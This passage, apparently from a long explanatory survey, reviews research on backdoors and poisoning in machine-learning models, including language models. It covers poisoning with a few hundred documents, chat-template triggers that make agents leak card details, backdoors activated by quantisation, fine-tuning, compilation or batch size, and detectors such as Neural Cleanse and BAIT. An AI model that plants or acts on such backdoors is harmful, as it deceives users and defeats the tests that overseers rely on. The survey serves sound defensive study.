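Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a normal document, then the trigger, then random gibberish. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the trigger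 and normal text otherwise.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 corresponded to noticeably damaged text, and the trigger caused increases of more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one.

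The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests only when the trigger came after the request. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

The example of the yellow square suggests why. Clean text doesn't contain the trigger, so adding more of it gives the model no evidence against the attacker's rule. Larger models also learn more from each example. Experiments on small open models, reported in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), indicate that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect under some conditions.

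The figure of 250 documents has clear limits. Producing gibberish is a very simple behaviour, and the largest model tested was small by current standards. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives realistic post-training, in which developers turn a pretrained model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

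Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous behaviour. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, including poisoned data, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. The backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run a program from the attacker's server. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest agent did so on 92.7% of requests that contained the file-path trigger, compared with 51.9% and 13.1% for the two smaller ones. A request counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5% and the clean one scored 58.3%.

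A rare string was a much weaker trigger, with a success rate of 10.5%. When Hu and colleagues cut the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, still ten times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests. That result comes from a single training run, and they did not test the file-path trigger at such low rates. Still, 250 documents is clearly not a general threshold, since the number needed depends on the behaviour, the trigger and the training that follows.

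### Getting poison into public data

Most poisoning experiments start with poisoned data already in the dataset. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied how an outsider could put it there. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains whose registration has expired, so anyone can buy the domain and serve different pictures.

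For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images listed in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. To see how many images an attacker would need, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 in a private copy of the dataset and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of trials. In a similar test, they made a safety filter flag a chosen image as explicit more than 90% of the time. Both attacks targeted particular images and used no trigger, but they show that altering a very small share of a web dataset can plant a behaviour. The researchers also bought a few expired domains and logged the visitors. Over six months, they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

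Attackers can also poison training data through Wikipedia. Many developers train models on snapshots of the site, which Wikipedia takes on a predictable schedule. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but if an attacker edits a page just before the snapshot reaches it, the edit stays in the snapshot even after volunteers remove it from the site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way.

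Carlini and colleagues checked two datasets for signs that somebody had already used the expired-domain attack. They looked for domains that had changed hands and now served altered pictures, and found no malicious case. At the time, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. After their warnings, the maintainers of six of the ten datasets they studied adopted integrity checks, which let a user detect a changed picture. The real attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal instead used content that users submitted.

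Public comment sections are another possible route. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance that a comment reaches a training set. They found comments on 3.4% of the web pages they sampled. In a simulation, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the quality filters:

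0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents. Automated posting makes this feasible. Graf and colleagues did not post on live websites, which may block bots.

They also measured the effect of planting comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as one carmaker or vaccine maker over another. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, a 1.3-billion-parameter model preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% for a clean model. After instruction tuning on clean data, the gap shrank from 19 percentage points to 2.6. Larger models generally kept less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. The results may differ because the planted behaviours differ. Clean conversations can teach a model to compare companies more evenly, but they seldom include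 a secret trigger, so they leave the model's response to it unchanged.

### Downloaded models and compromised software

Many developers start from a checkpoint, a saved set of parameters trained by someone else, and retrain part of it for their own task. A backdoor can survive this retraining. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model that classified American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The new model correctly classified 74.9% of clean signs but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A model retrained from a checkpoint without a backdoor correctly classified 72.7% of clean signs and 70.2% of signs with the trigger. When the researchers strengthened the neurons in the backdoored model that responded to the trigger, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

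Gu and colleagues also examined the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-trained models. Twenty-two listings gave no hash, a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed. The file of one widely used model did not match its published hash, and none of the 24 user comments on it mentioned this. The researchers suspected that the mismatch came from an innocent update. Their survey showed that checks were weak, but it did not uncover an attack. The problem has grown since 2017 because developers rely on far more outside material, and Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to fully vet that material.

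An attacker can also plant a trigger through the software that trains the model. In *(A)iSpy*, Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) built a malicious add-on for ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for training and running models. The add-on detects training images that carry a hidden signal, then amplifies their influence and replays them. With the add-on, a single poisoned image produced a backdoor that worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image datasets. Anyone inspecting the data would have to find that one image, and the malware scanners the researchers tried did not flag the add-on.

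Attackers have already compromised similar software packages. Rahaman and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a common file-compression package, and LiteLLM, a package for connecting programs to language models. Malicious code can therefore reach developers through packages they trust, but using such code to plant a trigger in a model during training has so far been demonstrated only in the laboratory.

An attacker who controls the model's architecture would have an easier task. Gu and colleagues sketched an ideal design in which a second small network detects the trigger and a final layer then replaces the normal answer. They ruled this out for their own attacker because the customer had specified the architecture and might notice an extra part. A developer who downloads a complete model has no specification to compare its architecture with. Reese and colleagues include architecture backdoors among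 the ways to place a trigger in a model.

### Chat templates

An attacker can also plant a trigger in a model's chat template, without changing the parameters or the architecture. Open language models usually come with a chat template, a short program that arranges a conversation in the format the model expects and marks who wrote each message. It runs every time somebody uses the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to such templates. These lines check the user's message for a trigger phrase and, if it is present, insert a hidden instruction before the conversation. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a similar attack, which also needs no training.

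Fogel and colleagues tested 18 models from seven families on factual questions. They altered the template to include a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when a prompt contained the trigger "please answer precisely". With both the altered template and the trigger, average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. Either one alone changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. The wrong answers were fluent. One model, for example, said Nikola Tesla's father had planned for him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

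The same method worked on agents, but less consistently. In a mock online shop, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server in all four trials with the trigger and in none of the three without it. On a standard benchmark for agents, the attack succeeded 19% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. Fogel and colleagues found that models that follow instructions more faithfully tend to be easier to exploit, because the attack depends on the model following instructions.

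Examining the parameters would reveal nothing wrong with such a model. The template is readable text, so a user can compare it with the original developer's version, although many companies alter templates for legitimate reasons. In April 2026, Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing open models, hosted over 1.8 million files in the format that Fogel and colleagues attacked, but these contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

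The evidence for this route comes from the researchers' own uploads, and they report no criminal use of it. They placed several poisoned models on Hugging Face, where automated security scans raised no warning, and later removed the models. They reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running open models. Neither company had committed to a fix when the researchers wrote their paper.

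## What sets off a dormant weakness after release?

The simplest way to set off a dormant weakness is to put the trigger for a planted backdoor in the model's input. The attacker who planted the backdoor does not need to change the model or the system around it.

An attacker who did not plant a weakness must first find one, which is much easier with access to the model. Anyone can download an open model and search it for as long as they like without alerting the companies that use it. Attacks found this way may also work on a similar closed model. Searching the closed model directly may take millions of queries, which its operator could notice. The search can also become easier after a model's release, as researchers publish better attacks.

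### How compression can change a model's behaviour

Many users don't run a model in the form its developer released. Large language models need a lot of memory, so people often compress them by quantisation, which rounds each parameter to one of a small number of allowed values. According to *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (2026), users with limited computing power typically download the full-precision model and compress it themselves. Any safety test of the original model therefore took place before the rounding.

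Compressing a moderation filter can make it allow a post that the original would block. Suppose the original filter gives each suspicious word a weight and blocks a post if the total exceeds 1.2. If a post contains two words weighted 0.7 each, the total is 1.4 and the filter blocks it. If the compressed filter can store only weights of 0, 0.5 and 1, each 0.7 becomes 0.5, so the total is 1.0 and the post gets through.

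If compression rounds weights to the nearest 0.5, every weight between 0.25 and 0.75 becomes 0.5. An attacker can therefore choose how the compressed model will behave, then adjust the original model's weights within such intervals without changing the compressed version. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) did this in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* with language models of up to 7 billion parameters. They trained a model to misbehave, worked out the interval around each parameter, and then retrained the full-precision model to behave well while keeping every parameter inside its interval. This guaranteed that the compression methods they targeted would turn it back into the harmful model.

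| Behaviour measured | Model | Full precision | Compressed (worst of three methods) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated code free of the tested security flaws | StarCoder-3b | 82.6% | 2.8% |
| Answers that mention McDonald's | Gemma-2b | 0.13% | 74.7% |
| Harmless requests refused with an excuse | Gemma-2b | 0.73% | 39.1% |

Before the attack, StarCoder-3b wrote secure code 70.5% of the time, less often than the doctored full-precision version. A user comparing security scores would therefore have preferred the doctored version.

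The attack depends on exact rounding, so small random changes to the parameters can disrupt it. When Egashira and colleagues added such noise to one model before compressing it, the share of its code that was secure rose from 18.5% to 97.5%, with no loss on standard benchmarks. Ten times as much noise ruined the model's ability to write programs.

These attackers had to distribute a whole model, but *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only an adapter, a small file of extra parameters that fits a language model to a particular task. The user adds the adapter to a trusted base model, tests the combination at full precision, and then compresses the base model. After compression, a moderation adapter in one example labels requests about a forbidden subject, such as controlled drugs, as safe, and in another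 example an adapter that rates financial news marks negative reports as neutral. The attack worked with five compression methods, and the attacker did not need to know which one the user would choose.

### Fine-tuning, compilation and deleted data

Fine-tuning can also activate a planted behaviour, even when the user's data are harmless. The idea goes back at least to *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024), which describes image classifiers with a concealed backdoor that further training reactivates. In *Watch your steps*, Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025) extended it to language models. They repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the starting model so that it behaved well before the simulated training but misbehaved after it.

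One of Gloaguen and colleagues' models mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of answers before fine-tuning. The share rose to 65.3% after fine-tuning on mathematics problems and 43.8% after fine-tuning on medical questions, but only to 0.6% after fine-tuning on general instructions. Some of their results suggest that the attack is not robust to users' choices, although they describe it as robust. On a smaller model, the rate after medical fine-tuning averaged 43.6% with the standard settings. It was 8.8% when the user trained an adapter instead of the whole model, and 0.6% when the user doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. An attacker who spreads a model widely may not mind if the attack fails for most users. The largest model they tested had 3 billion parameters.

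In image models, earlier attacks of this kind often failed when the user retrained the entire network. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) describes one that survives this. The attacker trains the network on the user's likely task and the backdoor, then trains it to ignore the trigger until somebody fine-tunes it. In one test, the user fine-tuned the network on pathology images from three hospitals and applied it to images from a fourth. The trigger changed the answer from "tumour" to "no tumour" on 71.8% of the tumour images, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Two older methods did this on 58% and 63%, so the improvement is uncertain in this test, but it was large on aerial photographs. The attacker has to guess the user's task and obtain similar data.

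Compilation changes a model much less than fine-tuning does. A compiler translates a model into a fast program for a particular kind of chip, and may reorder the arithmetic to save time. Computers round after each step, so the order can change the result. For example, if a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

Compiling a real model changes its outputs very little. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared three models with their compiled versions on 100 random images. The outputs differed by roughly a millionth or less, and no predicted class changed. They then built models that amplify the difference. In an early layer of these models, the signal from a trigger falls just above a threshold in the compiled version and just below it in the original. Across six image classifiers,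 three compilers and two types of chip, the trigger worked no better than chance before compilation and 96.6% to 100% of the time afterwards. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models.

Deleting training data can also set off a dormant weakness. Some operators let people withdraw their data, then use machine unlearning to remove its influence without retraining the whole model. In the attack described in *ReVeil* (2025), an ordinary user contributes poisoned examples together with camouflage examples that suppress the backdoor. The operator tests the model and finds no problem. The user then asks the operator to delete the camouflage examples, and the backdoor starts working.

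*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) reports control experiments on an attack of this type. Without camouflage, the backdoor was active from the start. Deleting random clean examples lowered ordinary accuracy about as much as the same number of deletions in the attack, so a drop in accuracy after a deletion does not reveal the attack.

### Batch size as part of the trigger

A backdoor can also depend on how busy the system is. Operators often process images in batches to save time, and in some networks the batch size can affect how the network treats each image. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Overflow*, used this in an attack on mixture-of-experts image classifiers. Such a network cuts an image into patches and sends each patch to a few of its many small sub-networks, known as experts. Each expert can take only a limited number of patches from a batch:

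capacity = (patches in the batch ÷ number of experts) × c

Any patches above the limit skip that stage. The capacity factor c is a setting that operators can lower to save computation.

Zou and colleagues planted a backdoor in an early layer and trained a later layer to cancel its effect, which the later layer can do only if it receives nearly all the image patches. The experts' capacity relative to the number of patches, c, was about 0.8 for batches of up to 32 images, and the cancelling layer worked. For batches of 128, c fell to about 0.3. These batches contained four times as many patches as batches of 32, but each expert could take only about 1.5 times as many. The cancelling layer lost much of its input, and the backdoor became active.

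The researchers tested two network designs on everyday photographs and on German traffic signs. The attack succeeded 3.1% to 8.9% of the time with small batches and 76% to 87% of the time with batches of 128. Accuracy on clean inputs fell by at most 1.3 percentage points. Four standard defences failed to identify the backdoor when run on small batches.

The trigger requires both a large batch and a bright patch in one corner of the image. A larger batch alone would not activate the backdoor if c stayed constant, because capacity would grow in step with the batch. The attacker therefore has to supply settings that lower c for large batches, and code that discards the most informative patches first. With the usual order of discarding, the attack's success rate at c = 0.3 fell from 87.0% to 69.4% on one network and from 83.6% to 42.0% on the other. An operator who used their own settings and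 code would probably avoid most of the danger.

### Exploiting biases in a running model

An attacker may be able to cause unintended behaviour in a deployed model without tampering with it. Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, turned a widely available nudity filter, which labels pictures "normal" or "not safe for work", into a crude classifier of faces. Their program searched for an overlay, a fixed set of changes to colour, brightness and shape, that would push the filter towards one label for one group of people and the other label for another. The program used only the filter's labels and confidence scores.

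They trained the overlays on 7,000 photographs of faces and tested them on 1,000 others, divided equally between the two groups, so guessing would score 50%. Three runs to separate black from white faces scored 73%, 84% and 86%. Runs to separate faces by age (25 and under against over 25) or by gender scored 64% to 66%. In all twelve runs on ethnicity, including extra runs to check this result, the search assigned white faces to "not safe for work". This suggests that the filter had already learned a link between ethnicity and nudity, perhaps from unbalanced training pictures.

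Nobody planted this weakness, which Cerreta and Costa call a backdoor, and it doesn't make the filter miss prohibited pictures. It also seems to have limited practical value to an attacker. Finding one overlay could take nearly 26 million queries, and someone with 7,000 labelled faces could more easily train their own classifier. The more important finding is that a model's answers can reveal information about people that its operator never meant it to use.

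### Changes without an attacker

The same processing steps can also make models that nobody has attacked less safe. Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary version of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for comparison. It complied with 4.4% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 22.5% after training on medical questions and 42.7% after training on programming exercises. A smaller version became slightly safer after the medical training, so the direction of the change is hard to predict.

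Compilation can also change the answers of unmodified models. Chen and colleagues compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. For 31 of them, they found a pattern that made the compiled version give a different answer from the original at least 80% of the time. The patterns were large, and the researchers began with images that the model scored almost equally for two classes, so ordinary users would rarely see such a difference.

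Sometimes only the model's surroundings change, as when D'Amour and colleagues tested retinal models on images from an unfamiliar camera. A new group of patients, or an update that sharpens images before the model receives them, would also leave the model's file unchanged, so checking the file would reveal nothing. Retraining changes the file and can introduce new errors if the new data are wrong, as when a bank retrains its fraud detector on fraud it recorded as genuine payments. Medical regulators can approve a plan for such changes in advance, and vehicle regulators have rules for software updates.

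### Testing the version that runs

A test result applies only to the exact system tested, including its parameters, numerical precision, adapters, compiler, chip and batch settings. Chen and colleagues built one model whose backdoor worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and chip, but only at chance level with five others. A supplier cannot test every combination its customers might choose, so the organisation that deploys the model has to test the final version. It should repeat the tests after every compression, retraining or deletion of data, because each produces a new model.

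Even an unchanged model needs testing on new cases from its current setting when the equipment or population changes. It also needs retesting when researchers publish stronger attacks. To catch an attacker who searches by trial and error, the operator can monitor queries for long runs of similar inputs.

A test of the final version reveals an attack only if it includes inputs that set off the bad behavior. The compressed models of Egashira and colleagues wrote insecure code in response to ordinary requests, so a security test after compression would have exposed them. The fine-tuned models of Gloaguen and colleagues also misbehaved on ordinary requests, but a user who tested only their mathematical ability might have missed it. For adapters, Li and colleagues propose comparing the full-precision and compressed versions on the same inputs to find new errors, which works only if the inputs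 include the subject that the attacker chose. The backdoors activated by compilation or large batches, and the one hidden in the pathology model, also need a trigger in the image, so tests on clean images would miss them even after the backdoor has been activated.

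## Can a hidden trigger be found or removed before it is used?

A tester who does not know the trigger cannot add it to a test image, but a planted trigger can leave other traces. Poisoned examples may stand out in the training data, the parameters may have unusual statistics, or a search may find a small pattern that changes the model's answer on almost any input. The traces an inspector can look for depend on whether they have the training data, other models for comparison, or plenty of computing power.

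### Odd clusters in the training data

In the earlier example, an attacker put a yellow square on 500 photographs of other things and labelled them "cat". The "cat" class then contains 5,000 photographs of real cats and 500 mislabelled ones. The trained model classifies them all as cats, but it uses features such as ears and fur to classify the real cats and the yellow square to classify the rest. This difference appears in the network's activations, the numbers its inner layers calculate before it produces an answer.

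In activation clustering, an inspector runs the training pictures through the model, records the activations, and groups the pictures in each class by how similar their activations are. If a class splits into a large group and a small, distinct one, the inspector looks through the small group.

Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, applied a related method to a network that classifies records of computer traffic as benign or malicious. They tied a backdoor to the time-to-live value, which limits how far a data packet can travel. For each record, they then calculated how much each of 121 features contributed to the answer:

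contribution = (value of the feature) × (slope of the model's output with respect to that feature)

One method groups records with similar feature contributions and treats the largest group as normal. It then compares each of the other groups with the normal one to find features whose average contribution differs sharply, since these may carry the trigger. An expert in the field then has to judge whether the group reflects an attack or a harmless quirk of the data.

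The method needs data that contains the trigger. In these experiments, having the trigger in 1% of the records was enough. In the language-model experiments of Souly and colleagues, poisoned documents made up a far smaller share of the training text. A buyer who receives only the finished model usually has no poisoned data to examine.

### Statistics of the weights

An inspector may be able to detect a backdoor from a model's parameters. The inspector first collects many models known to be clean or poisoned and, for each layer, calculates summary numbers such as the smallest and largest weight, the average and the spread. These may also include singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions. The inspector then trains an ordinary classifier to tell clean models from poisoned ones using these numbers, and applies it to the suspect model.

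Checking a suspect model's weights takes little time because it doesn't require running the model. But comparing individual weights is harder than comparing summaries of them. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, so the 500th weight in one model may not correspond to the 500th in another. One remedy is to sort each layer's weights by size before comparing them.

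Reese and colleagues report the effect of sorting in terms of AUC, the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1. For small digit classifiers trained from random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. For a group of models that developers had fine-tuned from existing ones, sorting lowered it from 1.0 to 0.80, because the position of a weight in those models carried useful information.

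Large models are harder to inspect this way because an attacker can spread a backdoor over many weights and change each one only slightly, especially if the network is much bigger than its task requires. The method also gives only a probability that a model contains a backdoor. It doesn't identify the trigger, so an inspector who suspects a backdoor can't show the supplier what activates it.

### Trigger inversion

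Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model. Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019, is an influential version for image classifiers. It relies on the backdoor being a shortcut, so that a small patch can move any picture into the attacker's class. Moving every picture into another class should take a larger change.

For each class t, the program searches for a mask m and a pattern Δ. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how much of the original picture the pattern replaces:

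A(x) = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ

The search minimises

(average of J(θ, A(x), t) over a set of clean pictures) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

J is the error measure from before, so the left-hand term is small when the model puts all the altered pictures in class t. The other term penalises large masks, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The result is roughly the smallest patch that makes the model put every picture in class t.

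The program repeats this for every class and looks for an unusually small mask. Suppose a classifier has seven classes, with masks of sizes 90, 94, 97, 100, 103, 108 and 20. The median size is 97. The distances from it are 7, 3, 0, 3, 6, 11 and 77, and the median distance is 6. Neural Cleanse multiplies the median distance by 1.4826 to put it on the same scale as a standard deviation, then divides each distance by the result. It flags small masks that score above 2. The mask of size 20 scores 77 ÷ (1.4826 × 6), or about 8.7, so the program would flag its class.

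The search takes much more computation than checking weight statistics. If the backdoor affects only pictures of one class, the inspector may have to try every pair of classes, which means 9,900 searches for a model with 100 classes. The method also assumes that the trigger is small and looks much the same each time, which isn't true of a filter that tints the whole picture. Attackers can also adapt. Reese and colleagues cite an attack that used extra training to make the triggers recovered by Neural Cleanse larger and therefore harder to pick out. Clean models cause false alarms too, because many have inherent backdoors.

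Even a successful search may return a pattern that few people recognise. In a 2024 competition, 100 people looked at recovered triggers and tried to pick the correct description of each from eight options. The second-placed tool, from the TrojAI evaluators, recovered a clownfish patch that 92% recognised, but only 17% recognised its strawberry patch and 5% its elephant-skin texture.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

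The TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, was the largest public test of these methods. The evaluators trained clean and poisoned models, and research teams wrote programs to tell them apart. In each round, the evaluators published one set of models for training, kept a second on their own isolated machines for testing, and held back a third to check whether detectors had overfitted to the models they were tuned on. Teams submitted their programs without seeing the second and third sets, so they could not examine those models by hand. Later rounds released fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one poisoned.

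The programme first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, so teams adjusted how confident their detectors appeared. One team achieved the best cross-entropy in a round by limiting its detector to two outputs, 0 and 0.92. Another of that team's entries separated clean from poisoned models better, with an AUC of 0.992 against 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy. The programme later made AUC its main measure.

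The table compares one team's weight statistics with the best reported trigger inversion result in the same round.

| Models in the round | AUC, weight statistics | AUC, trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detectors for images (February 2023) | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Agents trained by trial and error (July 2023) | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| The same task with a randomised setting (August 2023) | 0.95 | 1.00 |
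| Android malware detectors (November 2023) | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Detectors of hostile network traffic (February 2024) | 0.72 | 0.71 |

In four earlier rounds on image classifiers, the best inversion methods scored between 0.91 and 0.93. Another team's inversion methods scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of those rounds, so results depend heavily on how a team runs the search.

These scores make the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. About half the models in a typical round were poisoned, but a company that screens downloaded models would probably meet far fewer. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones would correctly flag 90 models out of 100,000 and wrongly flag 9,990, so fewer than one in 100 flagged models would be poisoned.

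Detectors also tended to work best on the models they were built for. The evaluators ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on the models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in their own round and poorly in both others. Another team's detectors improved over time, and some of its last entries did well in two rounds and reasonably in the third. In one round, this second team's early entries scored very well on the published models and badly on the hidden ones, but its later entries narrowed the gap. The evaluators found no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions.

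All three of those rounds involved the same task, and moving to a different kind of model was harder still. The evaluators could not run an image detector on a language model, and teams had to do significant work to adapt even a general approach to a new domain. Many detectors still worked when the network design changed but were sensitive to how the suspect model was trained, including its learning rate and number of passes over the data. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining detectors from one team, although the benefit on the held-back models varied.

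### Scanning language models

Trigger inversion is difficult for text because a program can't adjust a word gradually, as it can a pixel, and the number of possible phrases is enormous. The Purdue-led team avoided this problem with BAIT, which searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence, each word of that sentence strongly predicts the next. BAIT therefore tries every word in the model's vocabulary as a candidate first word, adding it to many ordinary prompts and letting the model continue. If the same continuation keeps appearing with high probability, the model is suspect.

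BAIT and detectors from other teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the April 2024 language-model round. In a wider trial on 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while adapted versions of older search methods averaged 0.61.

Four detectors scored perfectly in this round, yet Reese and colleagues describe the security of large language models as an unsolved problem. Both can be true because the round's triggers and target outputs were fixed sequences of words, and every trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators later tried the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, results varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker triggers had made little difference, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05.

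Other researchers have planted backdoors that respond to a whole subject, such as computer science, rather than a fixed phrase, and that remove a model's safeguards instead of producing a set sentence. Such a model would have no single sentence for BAIT to find. The programme also left out models with more than about seven billion parameters, and systems that reason at length or act as agents.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

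Better detectors cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable. In the paper's example, a bank hires an outside firm, Snoogle, to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but Snoogle wants to sell a secret service that tells customers how to change a few unimportant details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model always approves the loan.

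Snoogle can build this from a digital signature scheme. Such a scheme has two keys. The holder of a secret key can produce a signature for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. Snoogle treats each application as two parts, a message m and a string of minor details z. It adds a signature checker to the honest classifier h:

h̃(m, z) = Snoogle's chosen answer, if z is a valid signature of m
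h̃(m, z) = h(m, z), otherwise

To sell an approval, Snoogle signs m with its secret key and writes the signature into z. An ordinary application has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the two classifiers give the same answers on any test the bank can run. The bank would have to forge a signature to find an input on which they differ. The input must have room for the signature, which is typically hundreds of bits long and so fits more easily into a photograph than into a short loan form.

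This proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and much of modern cryptography depends on them. The result covers only black-box testing. A bank with white-box access might notice that the network contains a signature checker, but it still could not produce an input that triggers it.

Another backdoor stays hidden even from an inspector who has every parameter and all the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer. Training normally draws that layer's weights at random and fits only the final layer to the data. An attacker instead draws the "random" weights from a distribution with a secret direction. Adding that direction to any input reverses the sign of every hidden feature, and so reverses the network's answer. Distinguishing these weights from random ones would require solving lattice problems,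 whose difficulty is also the basis of encryption schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

| | Signature construction | Random-weight construction |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Any classifier | Certain networks with one hidden layer |
| Hidden from whom? | Testers who see only answers | Inspectors who see everything |
| Main assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems are hard |
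| Can an observer copy an activated input? | No, each needs a new signature | Yes, the same change works on every input |

In the random-weight construction, Snoogle tampers only with the random number generator. A bank could supply the data, prescribe the training program and demand proof that Snoogle ran it correctly, and still receive a backdoored model. To prevent this, the bank would also have to supply the random numbers or generate them jointly with Snoogle. The result also limits robustness tests, because a model with no adversarial examples can be indistinguishable from one in which every input has one.

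It is less clear how widely this white-box result applies in practice. Developers normally start a network with random weights and then train all its layers, and Goldwasser and colleagues did not show that the hidden direction survives such training. They call the construction a proof of concept.

### What poisoned labels cannot hide

In both constructions, the attacker controls the model's weights or the randomness in training. An attacker who can only add poisoned examples to a dataset has less power. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who acts only through the labels of training examples cannot achieve the same secrecy.

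The attacker labels training examples according to a rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, and the model learns this rule through ordinary training. A defender who has as many examples, correctly marked as triggered or not, can run the same training to learn a close approximation of the rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

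Kaneko tested this on four open language models with seven to nine billion parameters, trained to answer triggered inputs with a fixed phrase. In one kind of trigger rule, a secret key specified a single position in the input, and the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. In another, the key made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem, and neither attacker nor defender did better than chance. Triggers based on grammar, writing style or word statistics showed the same link between planting a rule and recovering it.

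The proof is about recovering a trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. The defender needs full access to the model and a supply of triggered examples, which may not exist until somebody has used the backdoor. In one experiment, an existing trigger inversion method supplied usable labels, but only for rules of moderate complexity, and the defender then needed more examples. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the poisoned inputs themselves to a secret key. It is probably most useful after an incident, when an operator who has kept the hostile inputs can work out the general rule and block new variants.

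### Neutralising a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without knowing whether one exists. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. In their example, a tax authority buys a model to screen returns for fraud. The supplier has rigged the model to approve a fraudulent return if the address is written in a particular way, such as "E 64th St." instead of "East 64th Street".

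Their method comes from research on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose that a program adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find 17 + 25, the user picks a random number, say 40, and asks for three other sums:

17 + 40 = 57
25 − 40 = 85 (modulo 100)
57 + 85 = 42 (modulo 100)

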